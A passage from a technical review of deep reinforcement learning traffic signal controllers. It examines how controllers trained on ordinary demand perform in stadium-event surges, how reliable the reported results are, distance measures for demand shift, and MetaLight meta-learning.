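If one queue shrinks from 14 to 10 while another grows from 3 to 5, the reward is (196 + 9) − (100 + 25) = 80. Let $\Phi_k$ stand for the sum of squared queues after $k$ more steps. The discounted total of all future rewards then rearranges to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k(\Phi_k-\Phi_{k+1}) \;=\; \Phi_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}\Phi_k$$

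The controller cannot change $\Phi_0$, the queues already there, so it maximises its return by keeping the squares of future queue lengths small. One queue of 60 adds the same penalty as sixteen queues of 15, so the failure in the surge did not happen because the reward penalised long queues too lightly.

The network that estimates the Q-values is a *dueling* network, which splits each estimate in two. One part, $V(s)$, estimates how good the current state is whichever phase comes next. The other, $A(s,a)$, estimates how much better or worse each phase is than the rest:

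$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{P}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big)$$

where $P$ is the number of phases. Suppose $V$ is −50 and the four advantages are 10, 2, −4 and −4. Their mean is 1, so the Q-values are −41, −49, −55 and −55, and the phase with an advantage of 10 gets the green. If $V$ were −500 instead, every Q-value would fall by 450 and the same phase would still win. A trained controller can therefore misjudge how bad a surge is and still choose well, as long as it gets the *differences* between phases right. (During training an error in $V$ does more harm, because it enters the targets for other states.)

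Rodrigues and Azevedo tried two sets of actions. In *phase selection*, the controller picks the next phase every ten seconds. In *time extension*, the phases keep a fixed order, and at the end of each cycle the controller can lengthen or shorten one green by five seconds or leave the timings unchanged.

### The base-trained controller in the surge

For the zero-shot test, Rodrigues and Azevedo trained a controller on base demand, then ran it in the after-event scenario. They compared it with the learning curve of a controller trained on that scenario from the start. The base-trained controller's travel times were clearly worse on average and very unstable, with some extremely poor results.

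The paper shows these results only as curves with shaded bands from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and gives no figures for the gap. The closest figure comes from a parallel test in which an incident blocks the left-most lanes of the east approach over 50 metres for two hours. There the base-trained controller also did much worse than one with incident experience, and in extreme cases travel times almost tripled. The surge may have had a similar effect. The paper also gives no zero-shot result for the before-event surge, so it doesn't show whether the same extra volume does less harm when spread over three approaches.

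### What a surge-trained controller achieved

Rodrigues and Azevedo do report average travel times for controllers run on the same scenario they trained on. The table below gives the averages over the last ten episodes, with phase selection as the learned controller.

| Demand | Fixed-time | Actuated | Learned | Learned controller's lead over actuated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent below base | 219.7 | 170.8 | 168.0 | 2% |
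| Base | 341.1 | 300.4 | 202.0 | 33% |
| Before event | 379.9 | 304.2 | 237.7 | 22% |
| After event | 413.6 | 319.4 | 306.0 | 4% |

The lead nearly disappears in light traffic, where there is little delay to reduce, and again in the after-event surge. After the event, the junction probably has little green time left to reallocate, so even a well-prepared controller can't do much better than simple rules. Both surges add nearly the same number of cars, but the learned controller's average delay rises by 36 seconds when the cars arrive from three sides and by 104 seconds when they arrive on a single approach. Concentrating the crowd on one approach seems to make it much harder to serve.

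The learned controller's average lead of 4 percent is probably real. Over ten runs, the learned controller averaged 306.0 seconds with a standard deviation of 11.7, and actuated control averaged 319.4 seconds with a standard deviation of 4.7. If the runs are independent and roughly normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about 5 to 22 seconds, but a randomly chosen learned run would still do worse than a randomly chosen actuated run about one time in seven. On base demand, this would practically never happen.

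The comparison probably favors the learned controller, because the actuated signal used the simulator's default settings, which a traffic engineer would have tuned. But the learned controller's figures come from the last episodes of training, when it may still have been making some choices at random to explore. The share of random choices fell from 50 to 10 percent over the first 1,000 decisions, or about 70 percent of the first episode. If it stayed at 10 percent until the end of training, the finished policy would perform somewhat better than those figures.

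The surge-trained controller beats actuated control by only 13.4 seconds after an event, so in the zero-shot test a base-trained controller needs to do only 4.4 percent worse than the surge-trained one to fall behind actuated control. Rodrigues and Azevedo don't report that comparison directly, but they describe the gap between the two trained controllers as significant and the worst cases as extremely poor, so the base-trained controller very likely did fall behind.

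Even when trained on the after-event surge, the time-extension controller did worse than the fixed plan, averaging 458.8 (standard deviation 36.4) against 413.6. It had barely beaten the fixed plan on base demand, and tuning did not bring it up to the level of phase selection.

### How the simulator measures travel time

In the table, actuated control's average travel time rises by only 6 percent when one approach carries 2.5 times its usual traffic. This small increase looks odd and may be partly due to how the simulator counts.

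Rodrigues and Azevedo label the results in seconds, but the caption to one of their graphs uses seconds per kilometre, which fits the numbers. In every row, travel time minus delay is between 66.7 and 66.8 seconds, the time it takes to drive a kilometre at 54 kilometres per hour. About 67 seconds of each travel time is therefore driving time that no signal can remove. The learned controller's delay is 42 percent lower than actuated control's on base demand and 5 percent lower after the event.

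According to *Calculation of Traffic Statistics*, a page of Aimsun's manual, the simulator calculates these per-kilometre figures when a vehicle leaves the network, so they omit any car still in a queue when the episode ends. *Statistical Simulation Results*, a page of the current manual, adds that the network delay figure excludes time in the *virtual queue*, where cars wait outside the simulated area because the entry road is full. The current manual also lists measures that include unfinished trips, and the 2019 version may have differed. But if the experiment used the exit-based figures, its surge results omit some of the longest waits.

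The episode length makes this worse. A two-hour surge in the middle of four hours leaves about an hour for the queue to clear. In the stadium-lane example with an unchanged green share, clearing took 3.3 hours after a surge half as long. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) shows a similar effect in a standard test problem. Cutting episodes short made the worst results look less extreme, so the average looked too good and the variation too small. At a junction, the cut-off would help the worst controllers' results most, since they have the most cars still waiting at the end. The true gap between base-trained and surge-trained controllers could well be larger than the graph shows.

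### Average runs and bad runs

Showing that the base-trained controller was unstable requires different measures from showing that it was worse on average. Suppose that, in ten hypothetical runs on a surge, eight end with a travel time of 330 seconds per kilometre and two with 900. The mean of 444 matches none of the runs, and the median of 330 does not reflect the two that went badly wrong.

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, separate two things that people tend to run together under "variability". *Dispersion* is the width of the distribution, which they measure by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. *Risk* is how bad the bad end is. For that they use *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, the average of the worst cases beyond some cut-off:

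$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\big]$$

$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the score $X$. The formula assumes that high scores are good, so for travel times we average the upper end instead. In the invented example, both quartiles are 330, so the interquartile range is zero, but the CVaR of the worst fifth is 900. The interquartile range therefore misses the controllers' very poor performance in the worst fifth.

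Some researchers drop the best and worst quarters of the runs and average the rest, which gives 330 here. Dropping the worst runs can make an algorithm look safer than it is, and Patterson and colleagues warn against it when failures are the main concern. They found rare catastrophic failures of DQN, which Rodrigues and Azevedo's controller uses, in nearly every test problem they tried. In a simulated moon landing, some agents flew off into the distance.

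Rodrigues and Azevedo's percentile bands usefully show the bad end of the distribution, but ten runs give very little information about a 90th percentile. In the invented example, the two worst runs are both at 900, so the 90th percentile is also 900. If one of them had been 330 instead, the 90th percentile would fall by more than half, to 387 under the usual interpolation.

The underlying failure rate is just as uncertain. With two failures in ten runs, its 95 percent confidence interval is about 3 to 56 percent. If one policy in ten fails, ten runs will include no failures 35 percent of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). It takes 29 runs to be 95 percent sure that at least one lies beyond the true 90th percentile.

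Patterson and colleagues describe a simple navigation task in which about 5 percent of DQN runs do very badly. None of the ten runs they sampled was a bad one, which had about a 60 percent chance of happening, so DQN looked better and steadier than it was. In that task, about 30 runs were enough for a reliable average.

Favorable results call for the same caution. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) changed demand by 15 percent in either direction and found a standard deviation below 0.5 percent of the mean across five random seeds. A 15 percent change is much smaller than a 2.5-fold surge from one side. Also, if one run in twenty fails, there is a 77 percent chance that five runs will include no failures.

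Chan and colleagues distinguish variation between training runs from variation between repeated trials of one finished policy. The ten replications in the 2019 experiment reflect chance in both the learning and the simulated traffic, so a wide band could mean that some policies are always bad in a surge, or that every policy is bad on some nights. Running each trained policy on many simulated surges would show which is true. If some policies are always bad, engineers can train twenty, test each in simulated surges and install a good one, but this achieves much less if every policy has bad nights.

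None of these measures shows differences among drivers within a run, because each run enters as an average over all vehicles. During the after-event surge, the east approach carries about 9 percent of the traffic. A policy that added 340 seconds per kilometre to those drivers' trips and changed nothing else would raise the average by only about 30 seconds per kilometre, which would look like a mild loss of efficiency.

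### Fine-tuning on the surge

*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train an existing policy on new conditions. Rodrigues and Azevedo trained a controller for 40 episodes on base demand, then continued training it on the after-event scenario. After only a couple of episodes there, it reached about the same travel times as a controller trained on the surge from scratch.

The researchers also tracked the network's *loss*, the gap between its Q-values and the targets it learns from. The loss jumped at the switch and then fell quickly to roughly the level of the controller trained from scratch. The jump is the closest the experiment comes to showing the cause of the failure, since it shows that the Q-values no longer fitted the traffic. But either extrapolation or outdated arrival rates would produce such a jump, so it doesn't show which was to blame. Some of the jump may also be due to longer queues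 rather than less accurate Q-values, because rewards depend on squared queues and the same percentage error therefore produces a far larger loss when queues are long.

The quick recovery suggests that most of what the controller had learned was still useful, because a policy that had to relearn everything would presumably take about as long as one starting from random weights.

A signal could not complete "a couple of episodes" on the night of an event. Two episodes are eight hours of simulated traffic with 2,880 decisions. Four of those hours are surge, which is more than twice as long as the slow departure after the Alabama game at Kyle Field. The simulator can also clear the road and replay the crowd after every bad attempt.

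Fine-tuning is much more plausible as preparation. Engineers know the fixture list months ahead, so they could fine-tune a policy in a simulator for each kind of event. They would need a decent estimate of the crowd's size, direction and timing, and timing can vary a lot even at one stadium, as it did between the New Mexico and Alabama games. They would also have to decide when to switch the event policy on and off, because Rodrigues and Azevedo did not report how the fine-tuned controller performed back on base demand. Networks often lose old skills while learning new ones, so it would be unwise to leave an event policy running on ordinary days without testing it first.

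### Training and testing on the same surge

Rodrigues and Azevedo conclude that deep reinforcement learning controllers must be trained on surges to be robust to them. This conclusion contains two claims, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

Rodrigues and Azevedo compared a controller that had no experience of surges with a reference controller trained on them. Their comparison is good evidence that a controller without surge experience can fail badly, at least for one junction, one surge and one learning method.

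The experiment does not establish that training on a surge makes a controller robust. The surge-trained controller was tested on the scenario it had trained on, with the same direction, the same factor of 2.5 and the same two hours. Only the random details of the traffic changed between episodes. Its good performance shows that the method can learn this surge, but gives little indication of how the controller would handle a crowd three times the usual size, or one that leaves by the east road because the police have closed the north one.

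The surge-trained controller might even have learned a harmful response to long queues. In its training, a long queue from the north usually meant that a large crowd was still coming. On an ordinary evening, a bus blocking a lane for five minutes could cause the same queue. Because the state doesn't distinguish the two cases, the controller could keep favouring the north approach and delay traffic on the others.

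The experiment's existing scenarios allowed a stronger test. The six scenarios (base, low-demand, before-event, after-event and two incidents) give 36 pairings of training and test conditions. Rodrigues and Azevedo report the six pairings in which the training and test conditions match and graph two in which they differ, both starting from a controller trained on the base scenario. Testing the before-event controller on the after-event surge would have required no new training.

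The experiment also doesn't show that a controller needs to train on events, because it didn't include the alternatives. A controller might cope if it trained on varied demand without events, which Kwesiga and colleagues tested later, or if its inputs included arrival rates. Rodrigues and Azevedo also credit the elapsed-time inputs and *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training, with making controllers more robust. However, they tested dropout against sensor failures and didn't compare performance in a surge with and without either feature.

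A later paper from the same group describes the 2019 result more carefully. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) describes the controller as able to handle sudden surges at one junction if it was trained on such surges. In the 2025 experiments on road incidents, training on incidents did not improve results.

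## Unfamiliar demand that learned controllers handled well

A controller can perform well in a surge it never trained on. Muresan, Fu and Pan (2019), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated the end of a big match at a single junction, much as Rodrigues and Azevedo did that year. Their controller had not been trained on events either, but its average delay was lower than that of both conventional signals.

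### A match crowd on a side street

At the junction, a main street crosses a minor one, no vehicles turn, and each street has its own signal phase. Every second, the controller either keeps the current green or switches to the other phase, but each green must last at least ten seconds.

The controller is a Q-network whose state is an 80-by-80 grid of zeros and ones. Each queue forms a column with one filled cell per waiting car, and any car slower than 15 kilometres per hour counts as waiting. Other columns encode the current signal, the hour and the day of the week. The network takes the last four grids as input and scans them with convolutional filters, the small sliding windows common in image recognition. The reward adds 20 points for each car that crosses, and subtracts 1 for each car waiting at a red light and 5 for each car left in the queue when a green ends.

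Muresan and colleagues trained the controller on 61 simulated days, in which the southbound side street carried 175 vehicles per hour in the late evening. For the test, they raised this to 600 for two hours from 9 p.m. They describe this as nearly four times the usual volume, but it is 3.4 times, and elsewhere in the paper they start the surge an hour earlier. In training, the side street had always been much less busy than the main street. The controller still shifted green time from the main street to the side street, and side-street drivers waited less than they did under the conventional signals.

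The controller's state included the time of day, which could have made this harder because the side street was always quiet at 9 p.m. in training. A policy that relied mainly on the hour would have kept favouring the main street, but this one responded to the queue.

It also had plenty of room for error in splitting the green time, since the side street stayed below capacity throughout. If the street has one lane with a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles per hour, 600 vehicles per hour need a third of the cycle, up from a tenth on ordinary evenings. Suppose the main street's busiest lane also needs a third, and lost time takes eight seconds of a 60-second cycle. The side street could then have anything from 33 to 53 percent of the cycle without either queue growing.

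The two conventional signals were weak baselines that night. The fixed-time signal ran a preset plan, and the actuated one was semi-actuated, which usually means that only the side street has detectors. Its evening plan was based on the busiest hour of an ordinary evening, with no match crowd. Beating these signals shows that the controller shifted green time in the right direction, but it may not have shifted enough.

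The result also comes from one simulated day, with one trained policy and one random seed, and the paper shows the delays during the surge only in a graph. A single day provides almost no information about how often very bad runs occur. There is some reason to worry about them, because during the first 30 days of training the controller still occasionally made a series of bad choices that caused major delays.

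### Fifteen percent more traffic in Kuwait

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, a June 2026 study by Yousef Alsaqabi of Kuwait University, uses a more realistic junction. Its layout copies one on Kuwait's Second Ring Road, and its demand follows hourly counts from sensors under the road. Four phases run in a fixed order, and a PPO controller chooses only how long each green lasts, between 15 and 60 seconds. The controller receives the queue and accumulated waiting time in every lane, the current phase and how long it has run.

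Alsaqabi trained the controller on ordinary weekday traffic, then scaled all flows up or down by 15 percent without retraining. In another test, the controller trained on several weekdays and ran on Friday and Saturday, the weekend in Kuwait. The table gives the average number of seconds each vehicle stood still.

| Test traffic | Learned | Actuated | Fixed-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, 15 percent lighter | 26.31 | 35.75 | 43.34 |
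| Weekday, as in training | 27.22 | 41.52 | 50.69 |
| Weekday, 15 percent heavier | 29.43 | 46.78 | 52.11 |
| Friday | 25.94 | 34.67 | 44.47 |
| Saturday | 26.61 | 40.19 | 48.56 |

The extra 15 percent of demand added about 2 seconds to delay under the learned controller and 5 seconds under the actuated signal, so the learned controller's advantage grew.

In the fixed-time column, delay rises by 7.4 seconds from the lightest traffic level to the middle one but by only 1.4 seconds after that, which is odd because delay normally climbs more steeply as traffic approaches capacity. This may be because the fixed plan served fewer vehicles than the learned controller at the heaviest level. There, the learned controller's average delay was 43.5 percent lower than the fixed plan's, but its average queue was only 41.6 percent lower. The study calculates both averages from the same total standing time,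 dividing it by the number of vehicles to get the delay and by the length of the day to get the queue. The two reductions can therefore differ only if the controllers served different numbers of vehicles, and the figures imply that the fixed plan served about 3 percent fewer. Presumably some cars could not get onto a full approach road, so their waiting did not count. If so, 15 percent more traffic was already too much for the fixed plan at busy times, and the learned controller's lead was larger than the table shows.

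The comparison with actuated control, on the other hand, probably favors the learned controller. The study's actuated signal sets each green by the number of cars waiting, from 15 seconds for an empty approach to 60 seconds for 50 cars. Ten cars get 24 seconds, although they would clear in under 10 seconds if spread over four lanes. A standard actuated signal would end such a green early.

In the weekend test, peaks are lower and come at different hours than on weekdays, partly because of Friday's midday prayers, and arrivals are more irregular. The learned controller's delay was 25 percent below the actuated signal's on Friday and 34 percent below on Saturday, which is useful evidence that the policy was not simply fitted to the weekday rush. But the state contains no clock, so a peak that arrives three hours late gives the controller much the same inputs as one that arrives on time. The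 weekend also seems to have been easier than the weekdays, since both conventional signals had less delay. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the controller would handle queues longer than those in training.

The study's small variation between runs is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. On ordinary weekday traffic, the standard deviation over five seeds was 0.07 seconds for the learned controller and also for the fixed-time and actuated signals, which are not trained. The study's settings list these as evaluation seeds, so the five runs probably tested one trained policy on five random versions of the same day, not five separately trained policies.

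Neither Alsaqabi nor Muresan and colleagues included a controller trained on surges for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the delay arose because the demand was unfamiliar to their controllers. Alsaqabi also excludes special events from the study's scope.

### Room for error

Spare capacity probably explains much of the good performance. The Kuwaiti junction's twelve incoming lanes carry about 36,000 vehicles a day, or an average of only about 125 per lane per hour, although the peaks and some movements must be far busier.

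The most direct evidence on spare capacity comes from Diaz, Dailisan and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Coordination Offsets for Signalized Arterial Intersections using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one PPO controller to set the offsets between five signals on a busy road in Arcadia, California, while the city's existing plan still set the green times. They then added 50 percent more car trips, a surge not included in training, and ran the midday version 70 times. The controller produced less delay than the city's plan at midday, and results in the evening peak were similar. There was no significant difference in the morning peak, although the controller cut delay by 13 percent on ordinary mornings. Diaz and colleagues explain that the roads were already heavily congested in the morning, and that any method would struggle with 50 percent more cars.

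The policy and the relative size of the surge were the same each time, so the loss of the morning advantage fits the capacity explanation well. That loss is still much milder than the failure in the 2019 after-event test. A controller that adjusts only offsets can disrupt the coordination between signals, but it can do little to deprive an approach of green time.

Extreme congestion can also make a bad policy hard to detect. *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential* found little difference between controllers in very light traffic and in over-saturated traffic, where the best policy is close to taking turns. A bad policy should therefore do the most harm between these extremes, where a good one could still control the queues. Rodrigues and Azevedo's after-event junction was probably near the upper end of that range, and the match-night junction in Muresan and colleagues' test was well below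 it.

### Fewer ways to go wrong

With two phases, any green time taken from the main street goes to the side street, except for the time lost when the signal changes. The controller only has to judge which of two queues matters more. With four phases, it can be right to end the current phase but still choose the wrong one to follow it.

Alsaqabi's controller has four phases and cannot skip any of them. Even if it gave one phase the minimum green and the others the maximum, that phase would still get 15 seconds of green in a 207-second cycle. This would be terrible service on a busy approach, but it rules out the worst case, in which a street gets no green. A fixed phase order doesn't guarantee good control, though, since Rodrigues and Azevedo's time-extension controller also kept one and performed poorly.

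Muresan and colleagues' test also avoided the problems that turning traffic can cause. In *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an Isolated Intersection*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a sudden surge of left-turning cars at a junction in Seoul with one left-turn lane on the approach. The learned signal controller responded, but left-turning cars spilled into the next lane and blocked cars behind them that were going straight. A second learned controller, which could also change the lane markings, opened another left-turn lane. When traffic was close to capacity and turning flows varied, the controller with changeable lanes served 1.41 vehicles per second, compared with 1.17 for the signal-only controller. Both had trained on varying turning flows, so the main obstacle was the road layout rather than unfamiliar traffic. Outside a stadium, where most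 of a crowd may turn the same way, a controller could choose the right phase and still leave much of the green time unused.

### Queues and flows close to those in training

A surge can be new to a controller without producing new queue lengths. At 600 vehicles per hour, ten cars arrive each minute, so a side street that gets a green about every minute never builds a long queue. Training had very likely exposed Muresan and colleagues' controller to queues of that size on the main street, and to longer ones after its own mistakes. Each cell of its grid is either empty or filled, so no single input could exceed its training range either, although the combination of a side-street queue that long and a late hour was new. The controller's early response would also have kept the queues short and the states familiar, which is the reverse of the extrapolation loop that Wigmore and colleagues describe.

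Some tests on "unseen" demand stay within the training range by design. *CVLight* (2021), a controller that uses data from connected vehicles, was trained on main-road flows that rose from 500 to 1,000 vehicles per hour per lane. It did well on three other demand patterns, but none went above 800 vehicles per hour per lane. Alsaqabi's heavier weekday is partly a test of this kind. Training covered a full 24 hours, so for much of the day a 15 percent increase produces a flow that the controller was already trained on at a busier hour. The increased flow exceeds the training range only around the peaks.

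Cabrejas-Egea, Zhang and Walton (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, tested controllers further outside that range, but only briefly. They trained several controllers at a constant 400 vehicles per hour per lane. In their simplest test, a two-phase junction without turns, demand twice peaked at 3,000 vehicles per hour over four lanes, or 750 per lane if the traffic was evenly spread. Their best controller had 22 percent less total delay than MOVA, a commercial system for single junctions, and 27 percent less than Surtrac, another commercial system. The paper says test demand reached five times the training level, but these figures give a factor of 1.9. Each peak lasted six minutes, so it brought only 35 more cars per lane than the training rate would have. They also tested only the best-performing controller of each type, which leaves out any bad training runs,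 and one of those controllers still did slightly worse than MOVA.

How well a learned controller handles a change in demand depends on whether the proportions between flows change, as well as on the size of the change. When every flow grows by 15 percent, each approach still needs the same share of the available green, so a policy that already divides green roughly correctly will continue to do so. A stadium crowd, however, changes the proportions. Kwesiga and colleagues found that a controller trained on one demand pattern did well on similar unseen patterns and worse on very different ones. Even an increase that keeps the proportions can seriously harm performance if it is large enough. In *SelectLight* (2026), when demand doubled across a network, independently trained PPO controllers performed 67 percent worse than if they had been trained on the doubled demand.

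## Loss measured against distance from the training traffic

If small changes in demand do little harm and large ones do a lot, engineers need a way to measure a change before they trust a learned controller with it. Taschin and colleagues tried to provide one by training policies on some demand patterns, running them on others, and comparing the loss in travel time with a statistical distance between the patterns.

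### Twenty-five training scenarios and five tests

Taschin and colleagues simulated a junction with eight movements. The controller is FRAP++, a Q-network that compares the phases in pairs and whose reward is the negative of the queue length. They trained it on five base patterns, each a list of hourly volumes for the eight movements. They made five versions of each pattern by changing the total volume by −20, −10, 0, +10 and +20 percent, then changed each movement at random by up to 20 percent. Vehicles arrive at random times during the hour. Of the five test scenarios, three vary the individual movements by a further 15 percent. The other two vary them less but have about 30 percent more traffic overall.

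They also trained a separate policy for each test scenario, as the equivalent of a surge-trained reference. A policy moved to unfamiliar scenarios without adaptation produced travel times 7 to 66 percent longer than these references did. The largest gap was in one of the two scenarios with extra traffic, where drivers took 245 seconds on average, compared with 147 seconds under the policy trained for that scenario.

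Two errors in the paper affect how to read these results. The caption of the table of volumes describes its rows as the five base patterns, but they fit the test scenarios, since the fourth row is nearly the second with 31 percent more traffic and the fifth is nearly the third with 29 percent more. The paper also describes the unadapted policy as trained for Scenario 1. It was presumably trained for Scenario 2, because it lost 7 percent in Scenario 1 and did best in Scenario 2, where it was two seconds faster than the policy trained for that scenario. If so, both policies were trained for the same traffic, and the two-second gap between them is a rough guide to how much chance affects the results. The paper reports no spread across training runs.

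### A distance that ignores volume

Taschin and colleagues measure distance with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL distance. They describe each demand pattern by its shares: $P(i)$ is the fraction of all vehicles that make movement $i$. The distance is then

$$D_{KL}(P_{\text{train}}\,\|\,P_{\text{test}}) = \sum_i P_{\text{train}}(i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{train}}(i)}{P_{\text{test}}(i)}$$

Suppose four approaches each carry a quarter of the traffic, and a crowd multiplies one of them by 2.5. That approach's share rises to 2.5/5.5, or 0.455, and the other three fall to 0.182 each. With natural logarithms, the distance is

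$$0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.455} + 3\times 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.182} \approx 0.089$$

If traffic on all four approaches rises by a factor of 2.5, each approach's share stays at a quarter, so every logarithm is zero and the distance is zero. A rise in volume that leaves the shares unchanged could therefore overwhelm the junction without increasing the distance.

The formula also treats all movements alike. If the shares are the same, a surge on a three-lane through movement gives the same distance as one on a single left-turn lane. A thousand cars also count the same whether they arrive over an hour or in fifteen minutes. But if the police ban one turn for the night, its test share is zero and the distance becomes infinite, even if only a few cars ever made that turn.

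The after-event surge in Rodrigues and Azevedo's 2019 experiment has a KL distance of about 0.08 from their base demand. Taschin and colleagues count distances up to 0.12 as small, so this surge would count as small on their scale even though it caused poor results. This is partly because the distance does not account for the one-third increase in traffic.

### Loss against distance

Taschin and colleagues conclude that loss clearly rises with KL distance. As a test of this conclusion, the table compares the two for the unadapted policy, assuming that policy was trained for Scenario 2. The volumes and distances are calculated from the paper's hourly counts.

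| Scenario | Vehicles per hour | KL distance from Scenario 2 | Policy trained for the scenario | Unadapted policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,344 | 0 | 85 s | 83 s | none |
| 4 | 1,758 | 0.004 | 110 s | 124 s | 12% |
| 1 | 1,303 | 0.41 | 79 s | 85 s | 7% |
| 3 | 1,314 | 0.52 | 96 s | 106 s | 10% |
| 5 | 1,691 | 0.55 | 147 s | 245 s | 66% |

Loss rises with distance among the three scenarios with about 1,300 vehicles per hour, but not consistently across all five. Scenario 4 is at almost no distance from the training traffic but has a larger loss than Scenarios 1 and 3. Scenarios 3 and 5 are almost equally far from the training traffic, yet their losses are 10 and 66 percent. No movement's share differs by more than two percentage points between these two scenarios, so both are about equally far from any plausible training pattern. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on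 which scenario the policy was trained for.

The interaction between volume and shares matters more for event traffic than either does alone, because a crowd leaving by one road changes both at once. Compared with the policy trained for that traffic, the loss was 14 seconds when almost only the volume changed (Scenario 4), 10 seconds when only the shares changed (Scenario 3), and 98 seconds when both changed. This fits the stadium-lane example, where a wrong split does the most harm when there is little spare capacity.

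The same problem appears in the paper's real data, which come from the junction of US-89 and West 1200 North in Orem, Utah (one sentence in the paper puts it in Salt Lake City). Taschin and colleagues trained on the morning peak in one experiment and the early afternoon in another, and tested on the other hours, including the evening peak. They attribute the poor evening results to a very different traffic distribution. But the evening's KL distance from the afternoon pattern is only 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the morning. The evening stands out for its volume of 1,973 vehicles, over 50 percent more than either of the other hours.

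The Orem results are too noisy to support firm conclusions. According to the paper's text, the unadapted policy did best in the evening in both experiments. This matches the tables for afternoon training, where it averaged 85 seconds. For morning training, however, it was the worst of the three methods in the tables, averaging 102 seconds against 87 for the retrained policy. If the columns are in the same order in both tables, the policy trained for the afternoon traffic averaged 82 seconds in one experiment and 62 in the other, an unexplained difference larger than any gap between methods.

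### Later attempts at a better measure

Two members of the group later separated the effect of volume from that of shares. In *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, Tonguz and Taschin (2025) trained a controller on one morning hour at another junction in Orem and tested it on 91 combinations of total volume and shares. They describe a true Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares running totals of the shares, but their formula takes the largest change in any movement's share. On average, 500 more vehicles per hour lengthened travel time by 76 percent, while an increase of 0.02 in distance lengthened it by 42 percent.

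Part of the 76 percent comes from heavier traffic itself, because the study had no reference policy trained at each volume for comparison. But with the shares unchanged, the controller also did worse when traffic was lighter than in training, which congestion cannot explain. Light traffic is easier to serve, so the policy must be the cause. This result is some of the clearest evidence of distribution shift in this literature, although it concerns light traffic rather than surges.

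Tonguz and Taschin suggest that a city could stop using a learned controller once the distance reaches 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles. In the four-approach example, a rise of only 23 percent on one approach would be enough, but a pure rise in volume would never trigger the switch. Distance is also only loosely related to travel time in their own real traffic data, where two hours with distances of 0.067 and 0.069 had average travel times of 315 and 635 seconds.

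A third measure uses counts instead of shares. Taschin and Tonguz (2025), in *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, divide the hour into five-minute intervals and compare each movement's flow in each interval using GEH, a statistic that traffic engineers already use to check their models:

$$\mathrm{GEH}(A,B) = \sqrt{\frac{2(A-B)^2}{A+B}}$$

$A$ and $B$ are flows in vehicles per hour, and engineers usually accept a value below 5. The distance is the number of intervals above that limit. When the stadium lane goes from 400 to 1,000 vehicles per hour, GEH is 22.7, so all twelve intervals of the surge hour count. (The units matter: the paper's version of the formula leaves out the factor of 2, and with raw five-minute counts it would give about 4.6, so the surge would not count at all.)

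They generated 20 scenarios, prepared a controller for each and tested every controller on all 20. The GEH distance was a statistically significant predictor of travel time for most controllers, but the KL distance, calculated from hourly volumes, mostly was not. This test is considerably larger than the five-scenario test behind the original claim, and its results are evidence against using KL distance as a warning signal.

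The test still leaves out surges. Every scenario has 4,000 vehicles arriving at random throughout the hour, with no rise in total volume and no sudden wave. GEH distance should reflect both, but nobody has yet shown that it predicts the loss they cause. Kwesiga and colleagues use a different measure, structural similarity, to compare their demand patterns.

### How MetaLight prepares a policy to adapt

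Measuring the distance is useful mainly if something can be done about it. Taschin and colleagues' paper is mainly about *MetaLight*, a method intended to let a controller learn new traffic quickly. Zang, Yao and colleagues (2020) introduced MetaLight as a form of *meta-learning*, which trains a network to be a good starting point for further training.

It builds on an algorithm called MAML, which looks for a starting point that gives a low loss after adaptation. Such a starting point can be a bad policy until the controller adapts, as an example with one adjustable weight, $w$, shows. Suppose the loss is $4w^2$ in one traffic scenario and $(w-10)^2$ in another. Ordinary training on both minimises the sum and settles at $w=2$. Now suppose the controller can take one gradient step, with a step size of 0.1, after it finds out which scenario it is in. The step moves $w$ 80 percent of the way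 to the best value in the first scenario but only 20 percent of the way in the second. The best starting point is then $w=8$, close to the best value for the second scenario, which is slower to reach. Before the step, the total loss is 260 at $w=8$ and 80 at $w=2$. After the step, it is 12.8 for the controller that started at 8 and 41.6 for the one that started at 2.

MetaLight applies this idea to a Q-network:

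1. Start with one shared set of weights, $\theta_0$, and give a copy to each of several training scenarios.
2. Let each copy control its junction, choosing a phase every ten seconds. After each choice, update the copy with 30 stored observations from its own scenario.
3. After every ten updates, draw fresh observations from each scenario and measure the adapted copies' losses on them. Adjust $\theta_0$ to reduce the sum of those losses.
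4. Give every scenario a new copy of $\theta_0$ and repeat.

At a new junction, the controller starts from $\theta_0$ and continues with the updates in step 2.

In Zang and colleagues' experiments, MetaLight helped least when only the traffic flow changed, the case closest to a surge. It cut travel time there by an average of 5.52 percent compared with the best alternative, an improvement they call not significant enough. That average leaves out the one setting of six in which MetaLight did worse, and including it lowers the figure to about 3.9 percent. When the test junctions had signal phases that were absent from training, the average cut was 22.57 percent. The best alternative was usually to continue training an existing policy, much like the fine-tuning in the 2019 experiment.

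### Fast adaptation compared with retraining

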